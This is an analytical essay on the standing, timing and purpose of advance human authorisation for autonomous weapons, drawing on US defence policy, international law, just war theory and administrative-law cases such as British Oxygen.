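# Permission given in advance and legitimate purpose when machines make lethal or high-stakes decisions

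## What does it mean to give a machine permission before it acts?

Advance permission is authorisation that people give a machine before the situation in which it acts has arisen. The crudest example is a landmine, which someone arms and leaves, and which explodes under whoever steps on it next. A ship's missile defence works the same way, though its conditions for firing are far more elaborate, and so does a government computer that decides claims by rules officials approved a year earlier. Nobody considers the particular person or object when the machine acts, so any judgement about it has to come from people who decided earlier, without having seen it.

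Most of the literature concerns weapons. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want international regulation of lethal autonomous weapons, or a ban, on ethical grounds. Much of that dispute is about what machines can do, but advance permission raises questions about people: who may give it, whether they can give it before they know the facts, and whether they are entitled to pursue the aim behind it.

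### A ship's missile defence, step by step

A warship might carry an automatic battery that shoots down anti-ship missiles. Weeks before the ship sails, officers and engineers set the battery's limits within the fleet's rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and against what a force may use weapons. They decide which radar tracks the system will treat as hostile, such as anything flying faster than 250 metres a second, below 50 metres, and on a collision course with the ship. They also block out the sectors of sky that friendly aircraft use and decide how long the automatic mode may run before someone must renew it.

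At noon on the day, the deploying commander, the officer who decides to activate a weapon in a given place for a given time and task, switches the system to automatic. The commander has judged that an attack in these waters this afternoon is likely enough, that airliners do not fly through here low and fast, and that a battery firing by itself is less dangerous than a missile getting through. Neither the commander nor the machine has picked a target, because there isn't one yet. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, identifies this as a core problem of autonomous weapons. The environment triggers the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know the specific target, or when and where the force will fall.

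Two hours later the radar picks up an object. The software measures its speed, height and course, compares them with the limits, and classifies the object as a target. This is the machine's first decision, in the thin sense that its output determines what happens next. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on such weapons, calls this step target selection. A sailor with the power to stop the engagement may be watching the console. If so, the sailor also has a decision to make, but the engagement continues unless the sailor stops it.

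Then the system fires, with the software setting the moment and the aim. Navies automate this job because a missile travelling at about the speed of sound covers 25 kilometres in about 75 seconds, and a salvo leaves much less time for each missile.

People chose a kind of object, an area and a period, and the machine classified the object on its radar as that kind. No person decided to fire at that particular object. If it was a stray private jet, an investigator will find no one who looked at the jet and misjudged it. The mistake was in the limits people set, their decision to activate the system there, or the machine's measurements.

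### Standing, timing and purpose

Whether a permission was a good one depends on standing, timing and purpose. Standing is the right of a person or body to give that particular permission. Timing is whether anyone could make the judgement beforehand, given what people knew then. Purpose is the aim, which is legitimate if the person giving the order is entitled to pursue it by these means. A permission can fail on any one of these and pass on the other two.

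Standing is the right to give permission. Suppose a fleet's orders allow only the captain to activate a ship's weapon system. While the captain is asleep next door and no attack is under way, a lieutenant switches the system on with exactly the limits the captain used yesterday and would have used today. An hour later, it shoots down a real missile. The aim was lawful and the limits were sound for those waters, but the lieutenant had no right to give the permission.

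*Timing.* The captain, who does have that right, wants to protect the ship from suicide boats as it approaches a harbour, and sets the system to fire on any small craft that comes within 500 metres. Fishermen use the same water. Whether a boat is attacking depends on how it behaves and how it answers a warning. Those facts do not exist until the boat arrives, so the captain cannot write a rule in advance that separates attackers from fishermen.

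Suppose a government, with its parliament's consent, sends the ship to help seize a neighbour's island. The captain activates the missile defence properly, in empty sea and with tight limits. It shoots down only missiles, all of which the neighbour has fired in self-defence. Every officer has acted within the authority of their rank and the machine has hit only what it was meant to hit, but the purpose of the mission is aggression.

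The three cases need different remedies, even if all of them can fairly be called failures of standing because nobody has the right to authorise an aggression or to authorise blindly. The captain's order would have fixed the lieutenant's case, and having a person look at each boat would have fixed the harbour case, but neither would have fixed the island case. Different checks would also catch different cases. Authentication, which proves that an order comes from its stated sender, would have stopped the lieutenant but neither of the captains.

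### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version of the directive said "human operator", and that the 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. The Congressional Research Service points out that the definition depends on the operator's role, and that the weapon's technical sophistication hardly matters. Weapons with mechanical triggers can qualify, as can those that use neural networks. A landmine fits the wording, though the directive exempts mines from its rules.

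The directive distinguishes these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of aircraft does not. A homing missile that a pilot launches at one chosen ship is therefore semi-autonomous, no matter how sophisticated its guidance is. The warship's battery is autonomous because its commander approved a class of objects and the software chooses which of them to attack. This is the most important distinction for advance permission, because the commander has authorised force against anything that fits a description rather than against a target a person has selected.

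*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, draft of 3 November 2026) proposes a replacement for the American definition. It covers machine-based weapon systems that, when working properly and activated by someone, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". The term "machine-based" excludes combat dogs, the incendiary bats that American researchers tried in the Second World War, and human soldiers, all of which arguably fit the American definition. Because the new definition describes what a weapon can do when it works properly, the rules still cover a weapon while it is broken.

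They give less weight to "contemporaneous", which they treat as a restatement of the usual view, but it is the more useful word here. "Further intervention" covers anything a human does after activation, whereas "contemporaneous input" covers only input at the time of the act. A drone might receive a revised target list by radio an hour after launch, lose contact, and attack an hour after that. Someone intervened after activation, so a lawyer might argue that the directive's wording doesn't fit, though its "can" probably covers the case. The newer wording clearly fits, because nobody was giving the drone input when it attacked. It also allows for human input at other times, including permission given in advance.

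Neither definition includes any test of standing or purpose. Lundgren and Wood favour leaving these out, arguing that a base definition should not prejudge whether a weapon is permissible, and they criticise definitions that do. In 2017 the British defence ministry used "autonomous" only for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. That usage excludes the warship's battery from the debate, even though its captain is still permitting it to fire at things no one has seen. In 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that stays close to the American one and adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people below.

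The wording of the American directive may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (Tan, 2026) gives one side of the argument that followed. Lundgren and Wood, writing two months after the deadline, still quote the 2023 wording.

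### In, on and out of the loop

*Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, uses a second set of terms to describe a person's role while the weapon operates. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon does nothing until the person completes the action, as with a pistol. With a person *on* the loop, the machine does part of the work by itself and the person can always step in, as a driver can with cruise control. With the person *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets on its own after activation.

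The last two are hard to tell apart. The entry's example is a sentry gun that a commander sets to fire at anything moving in a certain area and can also switch off. According to the entry, the off switch does not put the commander on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages targets itself. The entry classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun the same way, because people may oversee it but they monitor and react far too slowly to keep up. The US Department of Defense sorts the cases differently. Its category of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons covers those designed to let an operator step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, and it treats them as a subclass of autonomous weapons.

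The sailor at the warship's console is on the loop because the control panel provides a veto. But if four missiles arrive together, the sailor has no time to use it and seems to be out of the loop in practice. The permission the captain gave at noon then has to be good enough by itself, because a veto that nobody has time to use adds nothing to it.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often say it does. The directive asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise judgement when activating a weapon, well before any target appears.

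### Permission, control and blame

Many participants in the international debate prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Roughly, it means that people must keep enough control over a weapon for the use of force to remain their decision, but its exact meaning is not settled. Boulanin and colleagues list it beside "appropriate levels of human judgement" and "sufficient level of human involvement", and find that the proposals all require some human control over specific attacks but differ on how and when people should exercise it. Under their own, more definite legal standard, the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them as the law requires.

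People can control a weapon in three ways. They can restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets, task, area and duration or by building in a way to shut it down. They can restrict its surroundings, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians. Or they can supervise it and intervene. Most restrictions of the first two kinds are set before the machine acts, so this broad meaning of "control" already includes much of what an advance permission contains. It is clearer to use "control" only for what people can still change while the machine is acting. Someone can then have permission or control without the other. A commander who has given permission loses control if the radio link fails, and an intruder who hacks the console can control the machine without permission.

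Blame is assigned after the machine acts, under different rules from those for permission. In 2019 the UN expert group affirmed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", but that principle does not identify which person is accountable. *Warfare* suggests the operator who chose to use the weapon, while granting that this may look unfair when the machine does something unpredictable. Holding people responsible afterwards does not show that any of them had control at the time, because a chain of command can be held responsible for a strike on a target that none of its members examined.

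A sound permission can also lead to harm. The directive defines minimising the probability and consequences of failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which would be possible by never firing. Whoever approves a weapon on those terms has accepted some wrong targets in advance, without knowing who or what they will be.

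### Three bodies of law

The law on starting wars, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. Under the UN Charter, a state may do so in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Just war theory, the older moral tradition behind much of this law, also requires a right intention and a proper authority, meaning that only a body entitled to start a war may start one.

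The law on conducting war, known as *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, binds both sides, whoever started the war. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect, and must take precautions. Because these judgements concern particular attacks, the timing of a permission causes the most difficulty under this law. The captain in the harbour approach faces this difficulty. The captain off the island may comply fully with the law on conducting war while the government breaks the law on starting one.

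Administrative law governs how officials use the powers that legislation gives them. It does not set the rules of targeting, but courts applying it have long dealt with all three questions in civil life: whether the right official made the decision or could delegate it, whether a policy fixed beforehand stopped that official from considering the case at hand, and whether the official used the power for the purpose the legislature intended. For example, a court can strike down the refusal of a building permit if the official refused it to punish a critic of the mayor, even if the proper official made the decision and considered the application carefully.

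## Who has the authority to let a machine use force?

The captain off the island served in a war that a government had chosen to start. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) considers a different case, in which a state leaves a weapon system running in peacetime and the system attacks, starting a war that nobody chose. He argues that such a war lacks proper authority even if it is just in every other way. If he is right, no official has the standing to permit a machine to start a war.

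### A war that no government decided on

Phillips, crediting the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, distinguishes two uses of autonomous weapons. In the first, officers in a war already under way send a weapon to achieve some objective and leave the details to its software. In the second, a state deploys a system before any war, with no objective, and leaves it to determine whom to fight, when, where and how. Automatic nuclear retaliation would be of the second type. A warship's missile defence in peacetime falls between the two, since it can fire its side's first shot, but only at something already flying at the ship.

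Phillips's objection concerns the peacetime use. In his example, a state knows of armed groups abroad that mean it harm, but it is not fighting any of them. One part of its system gathers intelligence and another can strike. The intelligence part combines several pieces of information, drawn from more data than any human staff could read, and calculates that an imminent threat is credible enough to pass a set threshold. It also calculates that the government could not remove the threat by diplomacy, which meets the just war requirement that force be a last resort. The strike part then attacks. The system may notify human officers, but they may have no time to respond, and they could not change its course anyway.

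Phillips imagines that the attack goes perfectly. The threat was real, the machines distinguish fighters from civilians and kill only when necessary, and their own side loses nobody. He admits that this is very unlikely, but he picks the best case so that nobody can blame a malfunction for what is wrong with the attack.

The remaining question is who went to war. On the usual account, only a state that represents its citizens, and that other states recognise as doing so, may start a war. Here the government knew nothing of the attack until it was under way. Phillips concludes that the state did not decide to go to war, so the war was unjust and unlawful. He adds that, in practice, it is unclear whether such a clash would count as an armed conflict. If it did not, the people caught up in it might lose the protection that the law on conducting war normally gives them.

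Western states now mostly fight armed groups, and they identify the members individually from data about their movements, contacts and money. According to a count Phillips cites, US forces collected biometric data from more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011, a number equal to about one in six men of fighting age. Computers did much of the analysis in such campaigns, but people still decided whom to attack.

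### Whose act it is, and who had the right to do it

An obvious reply is that the state did decide, only earlier. It did not foresee this war, but it gave the system authority to protect its interests, and the system used that authority. Phillips takes this reply seriously because international law has rules for when an actor's conduct counts as a state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of any organ of a state is an act of that state. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

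Armies are state organs, so Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), automatically treats hostilities that an army conducts with AI as acts of its state. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin is less sure about weapons that no operator can override. She argues that attribution needs a causal link between a human's action and the breach of law, and she finds that link too weak if the human only deployed the weapon. In that case, she proposes treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control, which Article 8 covers.

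Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects this for two reasons. First, Boutin accepts that a state answers for a weapon whose operator has a nearly useless override, because officials chose to use the weapon. Officials also chose to use the weapon that has no override, so the same link exists. Second, and more fundamentally, the Commission never required causation. A soldier's act belongs to the state because a legal rule assigns it to the state and the soldier was performing a state function. The weapon is a tool the soldier used, however sophisticated it is. Gaeta worries that a state could otherwise disown an unlawful attack by blaming software nobody can explain.

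Her argument is convincing on responsibility, and the law of armed conflict supports it, since Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a warring party responsible for all acts of its armed forces. But it does not make the reply to Phillips succeed, because attributing an attack to a state does not show that anyone had the right to order it, which is what proper authority requires. Under Article 7, if a general starts a war against the government's explicit orders, the war is an act of the state even though the general had no right to start it. The same rules would make the state responsible for the machine's war whether or not anyone had validly authorised it.

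### The people who must be able to say no

Phillips answers the reply by drawing on *Legitimate Authority in War* (2015), in which the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji explains proper authority as a set of vetoes. A society must be able to stop a war that a government fights in its name, and a group must be able to stop a war meant to secure some public good for that group. Benbaji also gives a veto to those who will bear a war's burdens, but Phillips does not pursue that veto.

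In the Gulf War of 1991, the American government fought in the name of the American people and partly for the benefit of Kuwaitis. If most Americans had thought the war unjust, that would have been a sign that their government was fighting for private reasons. Objections from Kuwaitis would have been a sign that the rescue would do them more harm than good, which they could judge better than the American government could. In Phillips's example, the machine attacks before its own society or the supposed beneficiaries hear of the threat, so neither can object. He concludes that no state can authorise a machine to represent it in the required way.

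Benbaji defends the vetoes on two grounds. The first comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held, roughly, that an authority is legitimate if people act better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A government that obeys its people's veto should start fewer unjust wars than one that relies on its own judgement. This argument depends on who judges better, so it would weaken if a machine could reliably tell just wars from unjust ones. The second ground is fair political participation. People have a claim to take part in a decision to fight in their name, and a machine that judges well does not satisfy that claim.

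### A system that can be recalled

Phillips assumes that no one can stop the system once it acts "because, after all, it is autonomous". That does not follow, since an autonomous weapon can still have an off switch. A state could therefore try to restore the veto by making its system recallable.

Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), proposes two devices of this kind. One is a "jus ad bellum switch", a signal sent to a weapon to indicate whether a war is still on. It needs very little bandwidth, so very low frequency radio could carry it to submarines even after an enemy had destroyed the satellites. The other is a timer. An autonomous submarine hunting warships would stop if it went, say, 72 hours without confirmation that hostilities continue.

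Leys designed these for weapons that might keep fighting after a ceasefire, and they look sensible for that purpose. They would not have stopped the system in Phillips's example, because both switch the weapon to a defensive setting in which it may still fire at an immediate threat, and Phillips's system detected one. To meet Phillips's objection, a recall would have to stop defensive strikes too.

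A system could wait ten minutes before attacking so that an official at the defence ministry can cancel the attack. But the official cannot check the evidence in that time if, as Phillips supposes, no human could have read through it. The official's silence also does not amount to consent by the society, which still does not know about the planned attack. Waiting for the legislature would give up the speed for which the state automated the decision. The people the attack is meant to benefit, who may live in another country, have no way to cancel it.

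Advance permission is better with an expiry date. If it lapsed every 90 days unless the legislature renewed it in public, citizens would have a regular veto over the policy, though not over any particular war. The renewal vote would be almost useless for checking whether a given war is just, because the legislature would vote before the facts of that war existed. It would still have some value as a way for citizens to participate, and democracies already accept something similar when they let a border patrol return fire without a vote. But the patrol's exchange of fire is local, and its officers can stop. The wider the attack a system could launch, the harder it is to treat an old vote on the policy as consent to the war.

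So a recall removes Phillips's reason, that nobody can intervene, but it doesn't fully restore the vetoes. It helps most with slow operations, where people have time to find out what is happening and argue about it.

### Does a just war need an authority?

Some philosophers would say that just war theory can do without the authority requirement. MacIntosh argued in 2016 that robots could become "perfect administrators and enforcers of law", free of bias and fatigue, and that the rule of law therefore requires their use. On this view, the system in Phillips's example fights in the name of justice, and whether it expresses a nation's political will hardly matters. Phillips sees that this view undermines the claim that the machine acts for the state. He also sees the view's appeal, remarking that a sufficiently competent machine, free of human influence, would hardly have started the Iraq War.

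Cécile Fabre reached a similar conclusion in 2008, though she was not writing about machines. She argued that a war which meets the other requirements does not become unjust because the wrong body wages it. Others share her position, and a reviewer of her later book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews did not even consider her rejection of the requirement innovative. Parry (2017) observes that Augustine and Aquinas treated the authority requirement as central, at a time when many overlapping powers might claim a right to make war, and that recent writers have paid it less attention than the rest of just war theory. Parry thinks a qualified defence of the requirement is possible.

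Fabre extends the right to wage war beyond states to individuals and groups with a just cause, but it does not follow that a war can be waged without any person deciding on it. A rebel group that fights a just war has weighed its cause, its chances and the alternatives, whereas in Phillips's example no person has weighed these for the war in question. Even if theorists drop the requirement of proper authority, someone still has to apply the others, including just cause, last resort and right intention. MacIntosh can answer that the machine applies them better. That may one day be true, but a government that deploys the machine now is assuming it before the war exists, and other people will suffer if the assumption is wrong.

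### Submarine B-59 and the right of self-defence

Phillips's system attacks because it has calculated that an enemy is about to attack. That calculation might seem to give its state a right to strike in self-defence.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The crew had been unable to contact Soviet command for two days, the temperature on board had climbed to 45 degrees, and the officers thought the Americans were trying to kill them. According to Leys, the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and had prior authorisation to use them without direct permission from Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent because he believed the Americans were not attacking. Under Soviet procedure, his refusal blocked the launch.

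Many lawyers accept that a state may strike before an attack lands, but only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The wording comes from an American diplomatic letter of 1842 about the ship *Caroline*. The International Court of Justice has held that the necessity of self-defence is an objective matter, which leaves a state no discretion. An honest and reasonable mistake about an attack therefore creates no right to use force. Had B-59's officers fired, their fear would not have made the launch lawful. A machine's output cannot create the right of self-defence either, though it can indicate, correctly or not, that the right has arisen.

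By Leys's account, the officers on B-59 already had permission to use the torpedoes, but that permission left them to decide together whether the time had come. A rule written in advance might well have treated repeated explosions near the hull, with no word from Moscow, as an attack. A machine following that rule would have fired, because all the rule's conditions would have been met.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, Kleczkowska (2023) finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in general. Whether their use is lawful depends on how people programmed them and whether people activated them in the right circumstances. But she would exclude them from anticipatory strikes, because the legal concept is vague and the machines are unpredictable. Her rule would forbid the attack in Phillips's example but would leave the question of proper authority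 open. Leys is more permissive, though he would make a swarm of drones wait until it has been attacked before firing, unless human lives are at risk. If radar locks on to the swarm and a missile is likely to destroy a tenth of it, the drones may dodge, but may not fire until the missile has exploded. A state that sends only machines to a tense border can wait without risking soldiers there, which weakens its case for permission to shoot first.

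An attack by a machine might also give the other side a right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right when an "armed attack" occurs, and Leys doubts that an attack by a machine without a direct human order always counts as one. He relies on the International Court's judgment in *Nicaragua* (1986), under which sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack but supplying weapons to rebels is not. The comparison is weak because a supplier gives weapons to other people, who then do the fighting, whereas a state that deploys its own machine is using the weapon itself. Leys also cites the Court's treatment of naval mines, but in *Oil Platforms* (2003) the Court left open whether the mining of a single warship could be enough. Leys expects scepticism and suggests that courts could instead look at the level of damage, or treat small attacks by machines like minor border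 clashes, for which a state is responsible but which do not justify a war in return.

### From the legislature to the officer

When people have decided on a war, permission to use force passes down a chain, and each level can give only part of it. A legislature can authorise a war, pay for a type of weapon and restrict its use. The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without such a declaration must report to Congress within 48 hours and generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. This timetable depends on somebody having sent the forces and knowing where they are. If a legislature approved a peacetime system with no objective, it would hand over the decision to go to war, which the constitution reserves to it, and keep only smaller decisions.

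A head of government usually directs the armed forces and may respond to an attack before any vote. This authority includes telling commanders to defend a stretch of sea and approving rules of engagement that let them use automatic weapons there. On Phillips's argument, it does not include delegating the choice between war and peace, because a head of government holds that power on behalf of a society that can object.

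International law requires what lawyers call responsible command. Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja (2020), in *Command in the Age of Autonomy*, trace the requirement through several treaties and codes. Members of an irregular force qualify as prisoners of war only if, among other things, they serve under someone responsible for them. A warship must be under the command of a commissioned officer, and a military aircraft under that of a member of the armed forces. Responsible command matters because war gives armed forces rights that nobody has in peacetime, above all the right to take part in the fighting, and Massingham and colleagues insist that a state cannot outsource these rights. They argue that if a craft became so autonomous that no member of the armed forces commanded it, it would no longer be a warship or military aircraft.

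A commander does not have to be on board a military platform to command it. Liivoja and Massingham argue in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (2022) that a commander does not have to oversee every decision either, provided that the system fulfils the commander's intent. Under the test they propose, quoted in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), a device remains under command if a specific, identifiable person is "directing its activities and accountable for its behaviour". They apply this test to people separated from the device in time as well as in space, so it allows for permission given in advance.

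Both halves of the test matter, because a minister could sign a paper accepting blame for whatever a machine does next year and be accountable without directing anything. The system in Phillips's example fails because it has no objective and nobody directs it. The ship's missile defence passes because the captain set its task, area and duration. Machines that learn while in use are harder to judge. Massingham and colleagues ask whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning, and leave the question open.

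It must also be possible in practice to hold someone accountable. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that criminal responsibility for ordering or planning a crime, or for failures of command, assumes people with intent, knowledge and control. Gaeta thinks existing law covers more than critics suppose, because the person who launches an unlawful attack has carried it out, whatever the weapon did afterwards, though it is difficult to prove what that person intended. An officer who uses a weapon that has already hit the wrong targets might be found to have intended the next such hit.

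An officer can pass the test of responsible command without having the authority to permit the use of force. The lieutenant who switched on the ship's defences while the captain slept was identifiable, directed the system and could be court-martialled for it, but lacked that authority. Responsible command ensures that some officer is in charge, and the chain of command above has to determine whether that officer was entitled to give this permission.

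### Contractors

According to an article on Lawfare, two American uncrewed ships, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, reportedly carry a civilian master mariner on the bridge, which raises questions about their status as warships and the military commander's responsibility. For the use of force, who decides to attack may matter more than who steers. The Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* makes this point about a cyberattack launched from a ship. The ship's master can be a civilian, as long as an officer authorised by the state makes the decision and people under military discipline carry out the attack.

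Hiring a company does not let a state escape responsibility. SPIL Mumbai, a student society for international law, explains in a discussion of China's maritime militia that a state is responsible for bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority and for groups that act on its instructions. As with the disobedient general, this rule determines whose act it was, but not whether the contractor had any right to perform it.

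Software is the harder case, because engineers may set the limits that determine what a weapon attacks. A 2013 manual on air warfare by legal experts accepts that a "preprogrammed" craft can be a military aircraft, but its commentary requires the programmers to be under the control of regular armed forces. Engineers working for a company in peacetime usually are not. Gaeta adds that they would rarely be liable for war crimes, because their work has no link to a particular conflict. An officer can partly address this problem by examining the limits and adopting them as an order. An officer who activates the weapon without knowing what the engineers programmed it to treat as a target is accountable for the attack but can hardly be said to direct it.

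## Can judgement be exercised before the event?

An officer may know every limit in a weapon's software and still be unable to judge an attack whose circumstances do not exist yet. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that this makes autonomous weapons unlawful. They object that people who deploy such weapons fix their judgement by a rule beforehand, so nobody considers the individual case when it arises. The idea comes from administrative law, where lawyers call this fettering discretion. The objection would apply even to a weapon that never malfunctioned and hardly ever hit the wrong person.

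### The argument from bound discretion

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) presented the argument to a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. It is roughly as follows.

1. War today is an exercise of state power over individuals, so the duties of officials who hold such power apply to it.
2. Officials must consider each case in its own circumstances and may not bind their discretion in advance.
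3. The law of armed conflict contains a similar duty. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and that care must last until someone pulls the trigger.
4. A programmed weapon follows rules that people fixed earlier and cannot reconsider them, so whoever sends it out has bound their discretion.
5. Such a weapon therefore may not make the final decision to kill, as long as it has no real discretion of its own.

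The first premise departs from an older view of war. The Lieber Code of 1863, which governed the Union army in the American Civil War, treated enemy civilians as part of the enemy and expected them to suffer war's hardships. Lieblich thinks this view was defensible when equals fought each other. In today's wars against armed groups, often in places without an accountable government, the attacker may be the only body able to protect the people it endangers. The attacker is then rather like an official deciding about a citizen. Lieblich adds that a state may not treat foreign civilians in ways it would never treat its own. Lieblich also points out that a 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

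This premise fits a drone campaign over a failed state better than a war between two armies, and the war in Ukraine shows that wars between armies still happen. Lieblich tries to extend the premise to enemy soldiers. The usual moral ground for attacking them is that they pose a threat, so someone has to notice when a particular soldier no longer does, for instance because he is wounded. This argument is plausible for infantry but barely applies to the warship's missile defence, since an incoming missile has nobody on board.

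### What *British Oxygen* allows

Lieblich gives two reasons for the second premise. Considering a person's own case is a way of respecting that person, and officials who cannot adjust to events will decide badly in the long run because nobody can foresee complicated situations well enough. For the legal rule, he cites the English case *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, 1970).

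An Act of 1966 allowed the government to make grants towards new industrial plant. The ministry made a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and it argued that the minister could not set a rule for future decisions when Parliament had given him discretion. In the House of Lords, Lord Reid rejected this argument. He said a ministry that has handled many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, and may apply it if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The officials had considered everything the company put to them, so the minister could keep the £25 rule.

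The case allows officials to set rules in advance, including numerical ones, but they must remain willing to listen. By that standard, the ship's captain may adopt a policy of firing at anything low, fast and on a collision course, provided someone can take account of new information when it turns up. A sailor with a veto and enough time to use it can do that, but nobody can when a drone is out of radio contact and working through a fixed list.

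The condition is also much harder to meet with weapons than with grants. British Oxygen could write another letter, and the minister could change the policy and pay a year late. The fisherman in the harbour has a few seconds, and he can't put his case or appeal afterwards. I would therefore keep the second premise but weaken it to say that people may bind their discretion as long as new facts can still reach someone or something able to act on them.

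### How long does "constant care" last?

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Lieblich reads this as a duty on commanders and subordinates alike to keep exercising discretion throughout the attack. That is an interpretation, since the article never mentions discretion, and he claims only that "constant care" resembles the administrative duty. His reading is still the better one here. An opponent could argue that nothing "becomes apparent" to a commander whose weapon is out of contact, but accepting that argument would reward commanders for arranging not to find out.

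Whether the captain can exercise judgement in advance depends largely on what counts as one attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states the orthodox position, that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack. If the captain's order at noon is the attack, one judgement at noon can cover it, but if every firing is a separate attack, the captain needs to have judged engagements that nobody could yet describe. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits a firing better than turning a switch. Still, a commander who orders an artillery barrage does not reassess it between shells, and no one thinks that unlawful. One judgement seems able to cover several firings if the same facts will hold for all of them.

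One objection is that nobody can exercise discretion over bullets and shells after firing them either. Lieblich replies that the gap before impact is negligible and that circumstances rarely change within it. That is true of bullets but less so of cruise missiles, some of which fly up to 2,000 miles, although somebody still chose the particular building to hit. With landmines the gap may last years, and Lieblich accepts that mines may be indiscriminate precisely because they bind discretion. He thinks sophisticated weapons may be worse in one respect. Commanders know that a mine has no discretion and are likely to restrict its use, but they may treat a sophisticated weapon's apparent discretion as a substitute for their own.

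None of this justifies banning autonomous weapons as a class. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians regulates the use of weapons rather than the weapons themselves, so it can limit when and where a commander deploys an autonomous weapon but can't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The weakened form of Lieblich's argument is broadly consistent with this, because the captain in empty sea meets its standard but the one in the harbour doesn't.

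### Judgement in the programming

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) published a reply to the fourth premise in *Out of the Loop* before Lieblich spoke in Geneva. They agree that software is unlikely to make the subjective judgements the law calls for, but argue that people still make those judgements earlier, when they program the weapon and when they decide to use it.

Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that engineers could assign values to things that sensors can measure. The estimated probability that a figure is a combatant would fall if it is small enough to be a child, and rise if it is carrying a weapon or launching a missile. Someone would then set the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold its fire. Ideally, the commander would adjust that level before launch, accepting more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. Schmitt and Thurnher compare these thresholds to rules of engagement,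 and they expect armed forces to set them more strictly than the law requires because no person will be watching. The most important judgement is the commander's decision to send this weapon into this place. Whether that decision was reasonable depends partly on how many features of the surroundings the weapon can assess, how accurately it can assess them, and how fast the surroundings change.

If the harbour captain requires a probability of at least 95 per cent that a boat is attacking before the software fires, and the software's estimates are accurate, up to one in twenty of the boats it fires on will belong to fishermen. The captain's judgement about boats as a class may be defensible, but nobody has made a judgement about any particular boat. If a fisherman cuts his engine and holds up a net, he provides evidence that no engineer assigned a value to.

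Lieblich answers that moving discretion to an earlier time is exactly what the duty forbids. He argues that a commander who deploys a sophisticated weapon probably cannot predict how it will behave, and that people tend to rely too heavily on computers. But if the commander can foresee precisely how the weapon will behave, it is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. He also rejects the idea that engineers could avoid the problem by making the weapon freeze whenever a situation is too complex for it, because recognising complexity already takes discretion. And if people can adjust the weapon up to the last minute, it may not be autonomous.

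Neither half of the dilemma is true in every case. A commander does not need to foresee a weapon's exact behaviour, only the limits of what it might hit, which is close to the standard of reasonable certainty that Boulanin and colleagues proposed. A simple weapon can be good enough if hard cases don't arise where it is used. The dilemma is serious where fighters and civilians mix. In the harbour, a weapon that follows a rule about distance is easy to predict but will kill fishermen. Software that interprets how boats behave might spare most of them, but the captain could not tell beforehand which ones.

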